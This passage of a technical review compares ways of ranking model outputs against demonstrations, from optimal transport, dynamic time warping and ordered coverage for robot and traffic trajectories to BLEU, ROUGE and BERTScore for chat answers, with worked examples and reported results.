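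Tian and Goel describe their preference data as having "zero human cost", which is fair if it means that nobody had to rank any scenes. But a designer chose the five weights that determine which of two different faults counts as worse, and these in effect replace a large number of separate judgements by annotators. The labels reflect the drivers' views only where those views agree with the designer's weights, or where one sample is closer to the demonstration in every feature.

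That may be a worthwhile tradeoff, because five weights are easier to inspect and object to than the preferences in a million labels. Tian and Goel point out that companies often need to adjust a motion model to specific criteria, such as making better progress, and that features with a clear meaning make this easy. But this advantage comes from the designer's control over the outcome, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the preferences were already in the demonstrations. In practice, a designer who tries several sets of weights also needs a way to tell which is best, which means asking people if no reliable benchmark exists.

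### Features from a trained encoder

For robots that work from camera images, writing down the features is much harder, because a program would first have to locate the cup, its handle and the gripper in every image. An encoder avoids this by turning each image into a list of numbers that the program can compare. The encoder's training has in effect already set the weights that a person would otherwise choose, because it determines which differences between images produce large differences between the lists.

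Luu and colleagues tried three ready-made encoders. R3M was trained on first-person videos of everyday activities to relate frames to their order in time and to text descriptions. VC-1 is another encoder intended for robots, and SigLIP2 is a general-purpose encoder trained to match images with text.

| Encoder used for the ranking | Lift | Can | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| R3M | 96.7% | 89.3% | 72.0% |
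| VC-1 | 96.0% | 83.3% | 52.7% |
| SigLIP2 | 68.7% | 58.0% | 42.7% |
| Starting policy, before training | 44.0% | 42.7% | 39.3% |

This comparison is unusually clean because any difference between the rows comes from the preference labels. The images are used only to produce those labels, while the policies work from numerical readings such as joint and object positions. On Lift, where the robot has to raise a cube, R3M and VC-1 did equally well. On Square, where it has to fit a nut over a rod, the choice of encoder decided whether training helped at all. The 3-point gain with SigLIP2 is smaller than the variation between runs. Luu and colleagues had picked R3M after preliminary experiments in which it aligned behaviour better than ResNet50, an older image encoder. They could compare encoders by their final results because the simulator can check whether the nut is on the rod. A designer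 without such a signal would have to choose the encoder in some other way.

A learned comparison can also rely on features that don't indicate which output is better. For example, Tian and Goel trained a network to tell recorded traffic from simulated traffic. It was right 83% of the time, but it relied heavily on how smooth the paths were. When they used it to rank simulated scenes, it gave a fairly human-like scene with zigzag paths a 19% chance of being preferred, and gave a smooth but unnatural scene, with vehicles stuck on the road, an 88% chance. Smoothness distinguishes human driving from this model's driving very well, but it is little help in judging which of the model's own scenes is better.

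Even R3M fails on some preferences. Tian and colleagues tested it in simulations where a robot arm had to push two objects to a goal and the user wanted them pushed together, not one at a time. They scored 100 videos by using optimal transport to compare each video's R3M features with those of a demonstration. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.03 with the true reward, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. None of the robots they trained on scores from off-the-shelf encoders succeeded in more than about 10% of attempts.

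The two studies differ in their robots, distances and training methods, so the encoder alone can't explain such different results. The results probably differ partly because the tasks reward different things. Robomimic tasks reward completing the task, and an encoder that reflects progress captures most of what that requires. The pushing task also rewards completing it in a particular way. Tian and colleagues saw this contrast in a simpler simulation, using an encoder they had trained on 500 demonstrations to track progress. When the user cared only about reaching the goal, this encoder worked about as well as their own method. When the user also wanted the objects kept together, it gave high scores to robots that pushed them to the goal separately.

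### Fitting the features to people's judgements

In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023) argue that robotics researchers should treat getting the features right as a problem of its own. They suggest checking directly whether a robot's features capture what people care about, instead of relying on the right features to emerge while the robot learns the task. For example, the features used by a robot carrying a mug of coffee may include the mug's angle, or only how efficiently the robot moves.

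The method in *What Matters to You?*, called RAPL, does this by asking for comparisons before it measures any distances. A person ranks three videos of a robot from best to worst. The program takes the best video, *i*, as an anchor and assumes that the second-best, *j*, should be closer to it than the worst, *k*. It then adjusts the encoder to make this as probable as possible under a version of the Bradley-Terry formula in which the score is the negative of the distance:

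$$P(j \text{ closer to } i \text{ than } k) = \frac{e^{-d(i,j)}}{e^{-d(i,j)} + e^{-d(i,k)}}$$

Here *d* is the optimal transport distance between the encoded frames of two videos. If the current encoder puts *j* farther from the anchor than *k*, training adjusts the encoder to move *j* closer or *k* farther away. Training changes only the last layer, which reduces each image to 32 numbers. Human effort therefore goes only into deciding which differences between videos matter, and the remaining information comes from the demonstrations.

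Strictly, a ranking by quality contains no information about similarity. The best video might show a car passing an island cleanly on the left, the second-best a clean pass on the right and the worst a clumsy pass on the left. The two passes on the left may look most alike, but training would push the encoder to place the two clean passes close together, and so to disregard the side. That is useful if people don't mind which side the car takes, because the distance then no longer penalizes a good strategy for being different. But the encoder can learn to disregard the side only if the comparisons include such cases.

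In the 2023 simulations, a formula replaced the person and ranked the videos by the true reward. With 150 of these rankings, the rank correlation with the true reward in the pushing task rose to 0.59. Robots trained on the resulting distances succeeded about 70% of the time, the same as robots trained on the true reward. The success rate was about 65% with 100 rankings, 58% with 50 and 45% with 25. A network that learned to predict the reward directly from the comparisons did much worse, even with 300 of them. Heat maps of the images show that, with 150 comparisons, the directly trained network relied on the robot arm and the background, while the tuned encoder relied mostly on the objects and the goal area, which may explain the difference.

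That also made the tuned features easier to transfer to a different body. Tian and colleagues tuned the encoder on videos of one make of robot arm, then used it to score another make. The correlation was still 0.47. Similar features might help when the expert is a person, whose hand looks and moves differently from a gripper, but they didn't test this.

These results somewhat overstate how well the method works. The simulated person never made a mistake, and Tian and colleagues chose the videos so that good, middling and bad behaviour were about equally common, which they could do only because they knew the true reward.

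The real-robot trials in Tian, Wu and colleagues' 2024 paper are a harder test. A user ranked robot videos 20 times for each of three tasks: picking up a cup by its handle, picking up a bag of crisps by its edge without crushing them, and placing a fork gently in a bowl without touching its tines. The program tuned the encoder on those 20 rankings, then used distances to produce 200 more, and the robot learned from these by direct preference training. The user judged the robot's behaviour as good or bad in 15 setups. The table gives the share judged good.

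| Source of the rankings used in training | Cup | Fork | Bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 100 rankings made by hand | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Distances from the encoder tuned on 20 rankings | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Distances from R3M, without tuning | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Reward network trained on the same 20 rankings | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

With only 15 setups, a difference of 0.1 is one or two attempts, so the trial can't show whether the tuned distances or the rankings made by hand work better. But the gap between the tuned and untuned encoders is large enough to take seriously. Without tuning, ranking by distance made the robot worse at two of the three tasks. The demonstrations and the optimal transport were the same in both cases, so the ranking became useful because of the 20 human judgements about what to look at.

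Collecting 200 rankings for one of these tasks took about a day, so 20 should take about a tenth as long. Tian and Goel claim that hand-chosen features require no rankings, but those features rely on the designer's guess instead of evidence from a user. Ran Tian led all three studies, and he and Goel considered the approach for traffic. They decided against it because learned features might pick up spurious patterns and the human-tuned version had so far worked only in simple simulations.

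The real-robot trials partly answer the second objection, and the time needed for human comparisons need not be an obstacle. People working at the speed recorded in Tian and Goel's timing study would take under two hours to make 150 comparisons of scenes with 80 road users. Nobody has shown that 150 would be enough for scenes with so many road users, but five feature weights are far fewer numbers to fit than the last layer of an encoder.

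## Measuring distance between sequences of movement

Besides the features, the program needs a rule for matching moments in a sample to moments in the demonstration. Changing only this rule can reverse a ranking.

Suppose a gripper moves along a rail towards a bin, and its position is the only feature. In the demonstration, the gripper is at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3 at four successive moments. Sample A waits one moment before setting off, so it only reaches 2. Sample B makes the whole movement backwards. Sample C makes the right movement but is always half a unit too far along the rail.

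| Measure | A (late): 0, 0, 1, 2 | B (reversed): 3, 2, 1, 0 | C (offset): 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average displacement | 0.75 | 2 | 0.5 | C |
| Optimal transport | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 | B |
| Temporal optimal transport, window of one step | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.5 | C |
| Dynamic time warping | 1 | 8 | 2 | A |
| Ordered coverage (higher is better) | 0.368 | 0.007 | 0.135 | A |

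### Average displacement

The simplest rule compares each moment of the sample with the same moment of the demonstration and averages the distances. If the sample is at *x*ₜ at moment *t*, the demonstration is at *y*ₜ, and both last *T* moments, then

$$\text{average displacement} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert x_t - y_t \rVert$$

Sample A is off by 0, 1, 1 and 1, which averages 0.75. Sample B is off by 3, 1, 1 and 3, and C is off by 0.5 every time.

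This measure can't distinguish being in the wrong place from being in the right place at the wrong time. If a car leaves a traffic light one second late and then matches the recorded car's steady 10 metres per second, it stays 10 metres behind for the rest of the drive. *SURE* (2026) makes the same objection for robot arms. One person may approach an object slowly and close the gripper quickly, while another may do both at an even speed. A step-by-step comparison counts that harmless difference as an error.

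Sometimes timing matters, though. Two cars that cross a junction safely a second apart can collide if the first is a second late. Average displacement suits such cases if the sample and the demonstration start together and last equally long. Developers of self-driving cars commonly use it to judge predicted paths. Tian and Goel tested it on simulated traffic and found that realism rose as displacement fell, but only until the simulations were reasonably realistic. Training on displacement rankings made their model slightly less realistic.

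### Optimal transport

Optimal transport lets the program match any moment of the sample with any moment of the demonstration. It starts with a cost matrix, which holds the distance between every moment of one and every moment of the other. For the reversed sample B, the matrix is:

| | Demonstration at 0 | at 1 | at 2 | at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **B at 3** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **B at 2** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
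| **B at 1** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **B at 0** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Average displacement uses only the diagonal from top left to bottom right, where the entries are 3, 1, 1 and 3. Optimal transport looks for the cheapest way to match the moments. It describes a matching by a second matrix, the coupling μ, whose entries give the share of weight that the program moves from moment *t* of the sample to moment *t′* of the demonstration. Every moment carries the same weight, so each row and each column of the coupling must add up to 1/*T*. The distance is the lowest total cost that any permitted coupling can achieve:

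$$W = \min_{\mu} \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{t'=1}^{T} c_{t,t'}\,\mu_{t,t'} \qquad \text{with} \quad \sum_{t'}\mu_{t,t'} = \sum_{t}\mu_{t,t'} = \frac{1}{T}$$

For B, the optimal coupling puts a weight of ¼ on each of the four zeros, so the distance is 0 and the backwards movement counts as a perfect copy. The extra freedom doesn't reduce A's distance. A is at position 0 for two of its four moments, while the demonstration is there for only one, so some of that weight has to move to other positions. Optimal transport therefore depends on how long a movement stays at each position, but not on when it is there.

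In the traffic study, each road user has its own cost matrix and its own coupling, and the distance for a scene with *N* road users is the sum

$$d(\text{sample}, \text{demonstration}) = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{t'=1}^{T} c^{\,i}_{t,t'}\,\mu^{\,i}_{t,t'}$$

where each *c* is the distance between the weighted features of road user *i* at two moments. Crowded scenes get larger totals, which does no harm because the program ranks only samples of the same scene. But the sum also allows small improvements to outweigh a serious fault. If 79 road users are each 0.02 closer to the recording in one sample than in another, that sample ranks higher even if the 80th road user is 1.5 farther away.

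An eight-second scene has 80 moments, so each cost matrix has 6,400 entries. With 64 samples and up to 128 road users, a scene can require 8,192 couplings. Ranking requires computing each distance only once, but using the distance as a training loss or a reinforcement learning reward would, according to Tian and Goel, mean solving the transport problem at every training step.

Programs usually compute an approximate coupling, because exact solutions can take a lot of computation. For their robot videos, for example, Tian and colleagues use a regularised version of the problem that favours couplings with the weight spread out a little. The Sinkhorn algorithm finds such a coupling quickly. It replaces each cost *c* with exp(−*c*/ε), so that low-cost matches get large entries, then rescales the rows to the right totals, then the columns, and repeats the rescaling until both are right. A smaller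 ε brings the result closer to the exact answer.

Ignoring order works well when the order of actions doesn't matter. A robot clearing a table may pick up the plate and the cup in either order, and a rule that compares sequences moment by moment would penalise one of these orders. Ignoring order also suits questions of style, such as how hard a driver tends to brake. In the traffic study, every sample starts from the recorded situation, so a complete reversal like B's is unlikely. Tian and Goel's pictures of the couplings show that the weight in close samples lies mostly near the diagonal, although the formula does not require this, but they did not measure how often the order of events differed.

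### Temporal optimal transport

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward*, made optimal transport partly sensitive to order by letting moment *t* of the sample match moment *t′* of the demonstration only if the two are at most *k* steps apart. With *k* = 0, each moment can match only its counterpart, which gives the average displacement. With *k* = 3, every match in the four-moment example is possible, which gives ordinary optimal transport. As *k* goes from 0 to 3, the distance of the reversed sample B falls from 2 to 1.5, 1 and 0, while A stays at 0.75 and C at 0.5. B therefore ranks last when *k* is 2 or less, but first when *k* is 3.

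Their other change was to the costs. A single camera image can be misleading, since a gripper above a can looks much the same whether it is going down or coming up. So the cost of matching two moments is the average over a few successive pairs of images:

$$\hat{c}_{t,t'} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{h=0}^{m-1} c_{t+h,\;t'+h}$$

With *m* = 3, matching moment 1 of the sample with moment 2 of the demonstration also compares 2 with 3 and 3 with 4. On nine tasks from Meta-world, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, robots that used the new distance as a reward succeeded in 61.1% of attempts on average, compared with 35.5% for the better of two versions of ordinary optimal transport. All the robots learned from only two demonstration videos per task. Removing either change made the results worse, and medium-sized windows worked best.

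The window assumes that the robot and the expert move at about the same pace, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge. They tested this by keeping only every second, third or fourth image of the demonstrations, which makes the expert look two, three or four times as fast. In a task where the arm puts a ball through a hoop, the success rate fell from 94.4% at the original speed to 91.8%, 77.2% and 43.8%. Some of that drop may have come from removing images that showed important steps.

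Both kinds of transport also have a problem when the program scores parts of a run separately. Two runs with identical beginnings can get different scores for those beginnings, because the coupling depends on the entire run.

### Dynamic time warping

Dynamic time warping compares two sequences by keeping the order of events and letting the pace vary. It comes from speech recognition, which has to handle people saying the same word at different speeds. The program can match one moment in one sequence to several in the other. *A Robust Task-Level Control Architecture for Learned Dynamical Systems* (2025) lists the rules for matching: the first moments must match each other, as must the last, and the matching may never go backwards or skip a moment in either sequence.

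To find the cheapest matching, the program fills in a table. The entry *D*(*i*, *j*) is the lowest cost of matching the first *i* moments of the sample with the first *j* moments of the demonstration:

$$D(i,j) = c_{i,j} + \min\{D(i-1,j),\; D(i,j-1),\; D(i-1,j-1)\}$$

The three options inside the brackets are to advance in the sample, in the demonstration or in both. For the late sample A, the completed table is:

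| | Demonstration at 0 | at 1 | at 2 | at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A at 0** | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| **A at 0** | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| **A at 1** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| **A at 2** | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The bottom-right entry is the distance. A's wait adds nothing to its distance, because its first two moments both match the demonstration's first. A's distance is 1 only because it ends one unit short. B starts at 3 where the demonstration starts at 0, and ends at 0 where the demonstration ends at 3, and its distance is 8. C is half a unit from the nearest demonstrated position at each of its four moments, so its distance is 2.

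Filling in the table takes time proportional to the product of the two sequences' lengths. A Sakoe-Chiba band limits how far apart matched moments may be, which makes this faster and prevents extreme matchings. Some methods use a smoothed version of the minimum so that the distance can serve directly as a training loss, but this is unnecessary for ranking.

*Contractive Dynamical Imitation Policies for Efficient Out-of-Sample Recovery* (2024) notes that the distance is zero when two runs follow the same path at different speeds, and considers this desirable because robots usually need accuracy in space more than in speed. The distance would be a poor way to judge whether a driver goes too fast, unless speed is one of the features. With recorded readings, it is exactly zero only if the slower run contains no positions between those of the faster one.

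That qualification leads to a serious fault. Suppose the demonstration is still 0, 1, 2, 3, but the robot moves in steps of 0.1. A run from 0 to 3 passes through many positions between the demonstrated ones, and each adds a little to the distance, for a total of 7.5. A run of the same length that stops at 1 and stays there adds 2.5 on the way to 1, nothing while it waits, and 3 at the end for the two positions it never reached. Its total is 5.5, so it ranks above the run that completed the whole task perfectly. Huey, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video*, describe how a robot trained using such a distance can do well by remaining at an intermediate step until just before the end.

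The rule that both ends must match can also be inconvenient, for instance when the program compares part of a run with a whole demonstration. *Constrained Style Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Task Optimality* (2025) drops the rule, so one sequence can match any part of the other. If the sample needs to match only part of the demonstration, A's distance falls from 1 to 0, even though A never reaches the bin. This version is useful for comparing how a robot moves, but not for checking whether it finished.

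### Ordered coverage

Huey and colleagues wanted a measure that rewards a robot for going through all the steps of a demonstration in the right order, at any pace. Their method, ORCA, treats every moment of the demonstration as a subgoal. It first turns the distance between moment *t* of the sample and step *j* of the demonstration into a number between 0 and 1:

$$P(t,j) = e^{-\lambda\, c_{t,j}}$$

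This is 1 when the sample is exactly at step *j* and falls towards 0 as it moves away, faster if λ is larger. Huey and colleagues interpret it as the probability that the robot is at that step. The program then calculates *C*(*t*, *j*), the degree to which the sample has covered steps 1 to *j* in order by moment *t*:

$$C(t,j) = \max\{\,C(t-1,j),\; C(t,j-1)\,P(t,j)\,\}$$

Either the sample had already covered the steps that well a moment earlier, or it has covered the steps before *j* and is now near *j*. If *H* is the last step of the demonstration, the score at moment *t* is

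$$\text{score}(t) = C(t,H-1)\,P(t,H)$$

With λ = 1, the calculation for sample A is:

| Moment | A's position | *C*(*t*, 1) | *C*(*t*, 2) | *C*(*t*, 3) | *P*(*t*, 4) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.368 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.368 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.368 | 0.135 | 0.050 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.368 | 0.368 |

By the end, A has fully covered the first three steps and is one unit from the fourth. C is half a unit away from each of the four steps, and its four values multiply to 0.135. B ends at 0.007.

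With λ = 1, the negative logarithm of the final score is the smallest total distance at which the sample covers the demonstration's steps in order, with the last step measured from the sample's final moment. This total is 1 for A, 2 for C and 5 for B, compared with 1, 2 and 8 under time warping. Ordered coverage adds one distance for each step of the demonstration, whereas time warping also adds a distance for every moment of the sample. A slow run through all the positions from 0 to 3 therefore scores a perfect 1, and the run that stops at position 1 scores only 0.05.

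The same property means that ordered coverage ignores detours. A run through 0, 1, 9, 2, 3 also ends with a score of 1, while time warping adds 7 to the distance for the detour. Ignoring detours is useful when a robot fumbles a can and tries again. In driving, it could give a perfect score to a car that mounts the pavement between two demonstrated positions, unless a feature such as damage still differs afterwards.

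Partial credit for individual steps can also add up to a misleading total. In one Meta-world task, the robot must pick up a stick and push a bottle with it. Some robots trained on ordered coverage pushed the bottle directly, because the arm started close enough to the stick to get partial credit for the earlier steps. Huey and colleagues reduced this problem by first training the robots on temporal optimal transport, which encourages them to spend equal time on every step. When the demonstrations ran at normal speed, this initial training raised the average return from 0.33 to 0.57 of the expert's. The return counts the time a robot spends in a successful state, so it is highest for robots that succeed quickly and stay in that state.

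The main test used demonstration videos with distorted timing. The first fifth of each video ran at normal speed and the rest ran five to ten times faster. Across ten Meta-world tasks, robots that learned from ordered coverage earned 0.50 of the expert's return, compared with 0.11 for temporal optimal transport, 0.04 for ordinary optimal transport and 0.01 for time warping. These conditions suited ordered coverage particularly well, but the gap is very large. A simple rule that counted how many demonstration steps the robot had come close to earned 0.16, which was also better than the other three methods.

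### Scoring by gain in progress

Luu and colleagues adapted ordered coverage to stretches of a run. Scoring a stretch by adding up the scores at all its moments counts earlier progress repeatedly. Suppose one stretch shows a robot holding a can still above a bin, with a score of 0.9 before the stretch and at each of its three moments. In another stretch, the robot picks up the can, and its score rises from 0.1 before the stretch to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The sums are 2.7 and 1.2, so the first stretch scores higher because of earlier progress, even though the robot makes progress only in the second.

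To remove this double counting, they replace each score with its change since the previous moment. When the program adds up these changes, all the intermediate scores cancel, leaving the difference between the end and the beginning. For a stretch of *L* moments that begins after moment *t*,

$$\text{gain} = \text{score}(t+L) - \text{score}(t)$$

The waiting robot now gets 0 and the one that picks up the can gets 0.5.

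Luu and colleagues justify this step by claiming that the score can never fall during a run. That is true of the coverage *C*, which keeps its highest value so far, but the factor *P*(*t*, *H*) falls whenever the robot moves away from the final step. For example, a run through 0, 1, 2, 3, 2 scores 1 at the fourth moment and 0.368 at the fifth. Huey and colleagues claim only that coverage never falls, and they added *P*(*t*, *H*) deliberately so that a robot that reaches the goal and then leaves it stops earning a high reward. The gain step is still justified despite the mistake, because summing scores counts old progress repeatedly whether or not the score can fall, and a negative gain usefully marks the stretch in which a robot drops the can.

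However, it scores backtracking poorly. If a robot has to put down one object to free its gripper for another, a stretch that contains only the retreat may have a negative gain. Luu and colleagues list such tasks as a limitation of their method. Stretches also need to be long enough to contain real progress. On Square, robots succeeded in 54.3% of attempts after training on stretches of 100 steps, 71.3% with 150 steps and 72.0% with 200.

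Equal progress also does not always raise the score equally. For an exact copy of the demonstration 0, 1, 2, 3, the scores with λ = 1 are 0.002, 0.050, 0.368 and 1. The last move accounts for almost two-thirds of the total gain, so a stretch from the end of a run tends to rank above an equally good one from the beginning. With λ = 0.1, the scores are 0.549, 0.741, 0.905 and 1, and the first move brings the largest gain. In the trial with the GR00T model, Luu and colleagues compared only stretches whose starting scores were within 0.05 of each other. This helps in the later part of a task, but it does little to separate the early stages if most early scores are close to zero.

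### Changing only the measure

Luu and colleagues also ranked the same robot behaviour with different measures and trained a policy on each ranking. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts after this training. Before it, the policies succeeded in about 40% of attempts.

| Measure used for the ranking | Lift | Can | Square | Transport | Tool Hang |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered coverage, scored by gain | 96.7 | 89.3 | 72.0 | 58.7 | 56.0 |
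| Ordered coverage, without the gain step | 32.0 | 70.7 | 42.0 | 47.3 | 41.3 |
| Time warping | 90.7 | 70.0 | 72.7 | 45.3 | 30.0 |
| Time warping, scored by gain | 80.0 | 78.0 | 62.7 | 38.7 | 31.3 |
| Temporal optimal transport | 20.7 | 58.7 | 62.7 | 36.7 | 32.0 |
| Temporal optimal transport, scored by gain | 82.0 | 72.0 | 51.3 | 43.3 | 41.3 |

Ordered coverage scored by gain did best on four tasks and nearly tied with time warping on Square. Its lead over ordinary time warping was largest on Tool Hang, which has several stages, as one would expect from a measure that requires every step in order. But it also led by 19 points on Can, a much simpler task, so the number of stages can't fully explain the lead. Each figure comes from three training runs, and on Transport, time warping's results varied by about as much as the gap between the two measures.

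Without the gain step, ordered coverage averaged 46.7% over the five tasks, well below time warping at 61.7%. On Lift, training with it left the policy below its initial success rate of 44.0%. This may be because summed scores favour stretches from late in a run regardless of what the robot does in them. Most of the advantage therefore comes from combining ordered coverage with the gain step.

The gain step made time warping worse on three tasks, which is not surprising. Time warping gives each moment a value for how far it is from its match, and these values do not build up as the robot advances. Their change over a stretch shows whether the robot ended closer to the demonstrated path than it started, which has little to do with progress. The same should apply to temporal optimal transport, so its jump from 20.7% to 82.0% on Lift is hard to explain.

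Time warping did far better in the robot-arm study than in Huey and colleagues' experiments, where it was close to useless. Huey and colleagues' robots learned by trial and error with the distance itself as the reward, so they could easily learn that waiting added little to it. The robot-arm study used time warping only to rank existing behaviour, from people and from policies that succeeded fairly often. If few of those runs stalled for long, the small penalty for waiting would seldom have affected the ranking. A measure that is unsafe as a reward may still be adequate for ranking, at least until the model has changed enough to produce different behaviour.

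Luu and colleagues did not include average displacement or ordinary optimal transport, so their comparison doesn't show how the traffic study's measure would do on these tasks. They also tested labels from Robometer, a large network trained to judge a robot's progress from video. Robometer came close to ordered coverage on Can, at 85.3%, but reached only 28.0% to 40.0% on the other four tasks and took about 31 times as long to score a run.

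In the table below, *T* is the number of moments in the sample and *H* the number in the demonstration.

| Measure | What it ignores | Computing cost | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average displacement | Whether an error is one of place or of timing | *T* distances | Runs with the same start and length, where being late is a fault in itself |
| Optimal transport | The order of events | *T* × *H* distances, then repeated passes to find the coupling | Behaviour where what happens, and for how long, matters more than when |
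| Temporal optimal transport | The order of events within the window | At most *T* × *H* distances, then repeated passes | Ordered tasks in which the model and the expert keep a similar pace |
| Dynamic time warping | Speed and pauses | *T* × *H* table entries, fewer with a band | Following a path at any pace, if the samples seldom stall |
| Ordered coverage, scored by gain | Speed, and detours between the demonstrated steps | *T* × *H* table entries for each demonstration | Tasks with stages in a fixed order and little need to backtrack |

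## Measuring similarity between texts

Ranking a chat model's answers by their similarity to a written demonstration requires a way to measure the distance between texts. A program can compare two speeds by subtracting one from the other, but words have no numerical scale. Counting shared words is unreliable, because two sentences can contradict each other while sharing almost every word, or mean the same thing while sharing almost none.

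Suppose the reference answer is "The meeting is on Tuesday at noon", and the model produces two samples:

- A: "The meeting is on Thursday at noon"
- B: "It takes place Tuesday at 12"

B is correct, but anyone who relied on A would miss the meeting, so a good measure should place B closer to the reference answer.

### Counting shared word sequences

BLEU, a measure that researchers developed for machine translation, counts the word sequences that a sample shares with the reference answer. For each sequence length *n*, the precision *p*ₙ is the share of the sample's *n*-word sequences that also occur in the reference. A repeated sequence counts only as often as the reference contains it, so a sample gains nothing by saying "meeting" five times. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, give the full formula:

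$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot \exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n \log p_n\right) \qquad BP = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

*c* is the length of the sample and *r* is the length of the reference. Standard BLEU uses sequences of up to four words, but sequences of up to two are enough for this example. With equal weights *w*ₙ, the second factor is then the square root of the product *p*₁*p*₂.

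The factor *BP* is the brevity penalty. Without it, the sample "at noon" would get a perfect score of 1, because both of its words and its only two-word sequence are in the reference. The penalty reduces the score to 0.08.

Six of sample A's seven words appear in the reference, as do four of its six two-word sequences, all but "on Thursday" and "Thursday at". A is as long as the reference, so it gets no length penalty, and its score is √(6/7 × 4/6), or 0.76. Sample B shares two of its six words, "Tuesday" and "at", and one of its five two-word sequences with the reference. It is also one word shorter than the reference, so its score is multiplied by a length penalty of 0.85, giving 0.85 × √(2/6 × 1/5), or 0.22. The wrong answer, A, therefore scores much higher than B.

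ROUGE counts the same matches but divides by the number of sequences in the reference instead of the sample:

$$\text{ROUGE-}n = \frac{\text{shared } n\text{-word sequences}}{n\text{-word sequences in the reference}}$$

A variant called ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. For A, this is "The meeting is on at noon", which covers six of the reference's seven words. For B, it is "Tuesday at".

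| Measure | A (wrong day) | B (right day, other words) |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, up to two words | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| BLEU, up to four words | 0.49 | 0 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| ROUGE-L, as a share of the reference | 0.86 | 0.29 |

Four-word BLEU gives B zero because B shares no three-word sequence with the reference. Programs usually add a small correction called smoothing to avoid such zeros, but smoothing wouldn't put B ahead.

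BLEU penalises wording that is not in the reference, whereas ROUGE, in the form above, penalises only omissions. "The meeting is on Monday Tuesday Wednesday Thursday at noon" gets a ROUGE-1 of 1 because it contains every word of the reference, but its two-word BLEU is only 0.56.

One possible fix is to add reference answers with different wording. BLEU allows this and counts a sequence as a match if it occurs in any reference. If the second reference is "It takes place on Tuesday at 12", which is B with one extra word, B's score rises to 0.76, the same as A's. Adding references can help a correct answer with unusual wording, but a wrong answer that copies the usual wording keeps all its matches.

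The example is deliberately hard for these measures, because A differs from the reference in only one word, and that word makes the answer wrong. Wrong answers usually differ in other ways too. Chang and colleagues describe a case in which a user asked for the world population in 2000, in both Ukrainian and English. One answer shared the correct figure of 6.1 billion and the language labels with the reference, and it had the higher BLEU score, 0.18 against 0.10. BLEU scores match human judgments more often than the measure's reputation suggests.

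### Comparing meanings with an encoder

BERTScore replaces exact matches with degrees of similarity. An encoder turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding text. For each token in the reference, the program finds the most similar token in the sample, then averages these best similarities. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reference Answers*, use this version, called recall:

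$$R_{\text{BERT}}(y, y^*) = \frac{1}{|y^*|}\sum_{\omega^*_j \in y^*} \max_{\omega_i \in y} \; \omega_i^{\top}\omega^*_j$$

Here *y* is the sample, *y*\* is the reference answer, and each *ω* is the list of numbers that represents a token. Precision does the same for the sample's tokens, and F1 combines the two. BERTScore gives a higher score to a sample that has a counterpart for everything in the reference, even if the wording is different. For example, it should score "12" as close to "noon", which BLEU cannot do.

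This may not be enough to put B first. For simplicity, this example counts each word as one token and gives identical words a similarity of 1. Six of the reference's words have an exact counterpart in A, and "Tuesday" is matched with "Thursday". If the similarity of those two words is *s*, A's recall is (6 + *s*)/7. B has exact counterparts for only "Tuesday" and "at". To beat A, its best matches for the other five words ("The", "meeting", "is", "on" and "noon") must add up to more than 4 + *s*. Even if *s* were 0, those five matches would have to average more than 0.8. If *s* were 0.8, which is more plausible because people use the names of weekdays in similar sentences, the average would have to be above 0.96. BERTScore is therefore likely to narrow the gap but still give the wrong answer the higher score.

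Giving important words more weight helps. If only "meeting", "Tuesday" and "noon" counted, B would score higher whenever its matches for "meeting" and "noon" added up to more than 1 + *s*. But that still depends on the encoder treating Tuesday and Thursday as quite different.

A simpler method is to turn each text as a whole into one list of numbers, *e*(*y*), and compare the directions of the two lists:

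$$\text{similarity}(y, y^*) = \frac{e(y) \cdot e(y^*)}{\lVert e(y)\rVert \, \lVert e(y^*)\rVert}$$

This gives higher scores to texts with the same overall content, whatever their wording or sentence order. B can score higher if the encoder places the two weekdays further apart than "The meeting is" and "It takes place", but the formula doesn't guarantee this. The problem is worse for long answers because one wrong date among 200 words will hardly change the direction of the whole list.

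### The probability of the reference answer

Many chat models write out some reasoning before they answer. That allows a measure which doesn't compare the sampled answer with the reference at all. The program keeps the sampled reasoning *z*, puts the reference answer after it, and calculates how probable the model finds that answer:

$$\text{score}(z) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p\left(y^*_j \mid x, z, y^*_1, \dots, y^*_{j-1}\right)$$

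Here *x* is the question and *m* is the number of tokens in the reference. This measure rewards reasoning that leads the model towards the reference answer.

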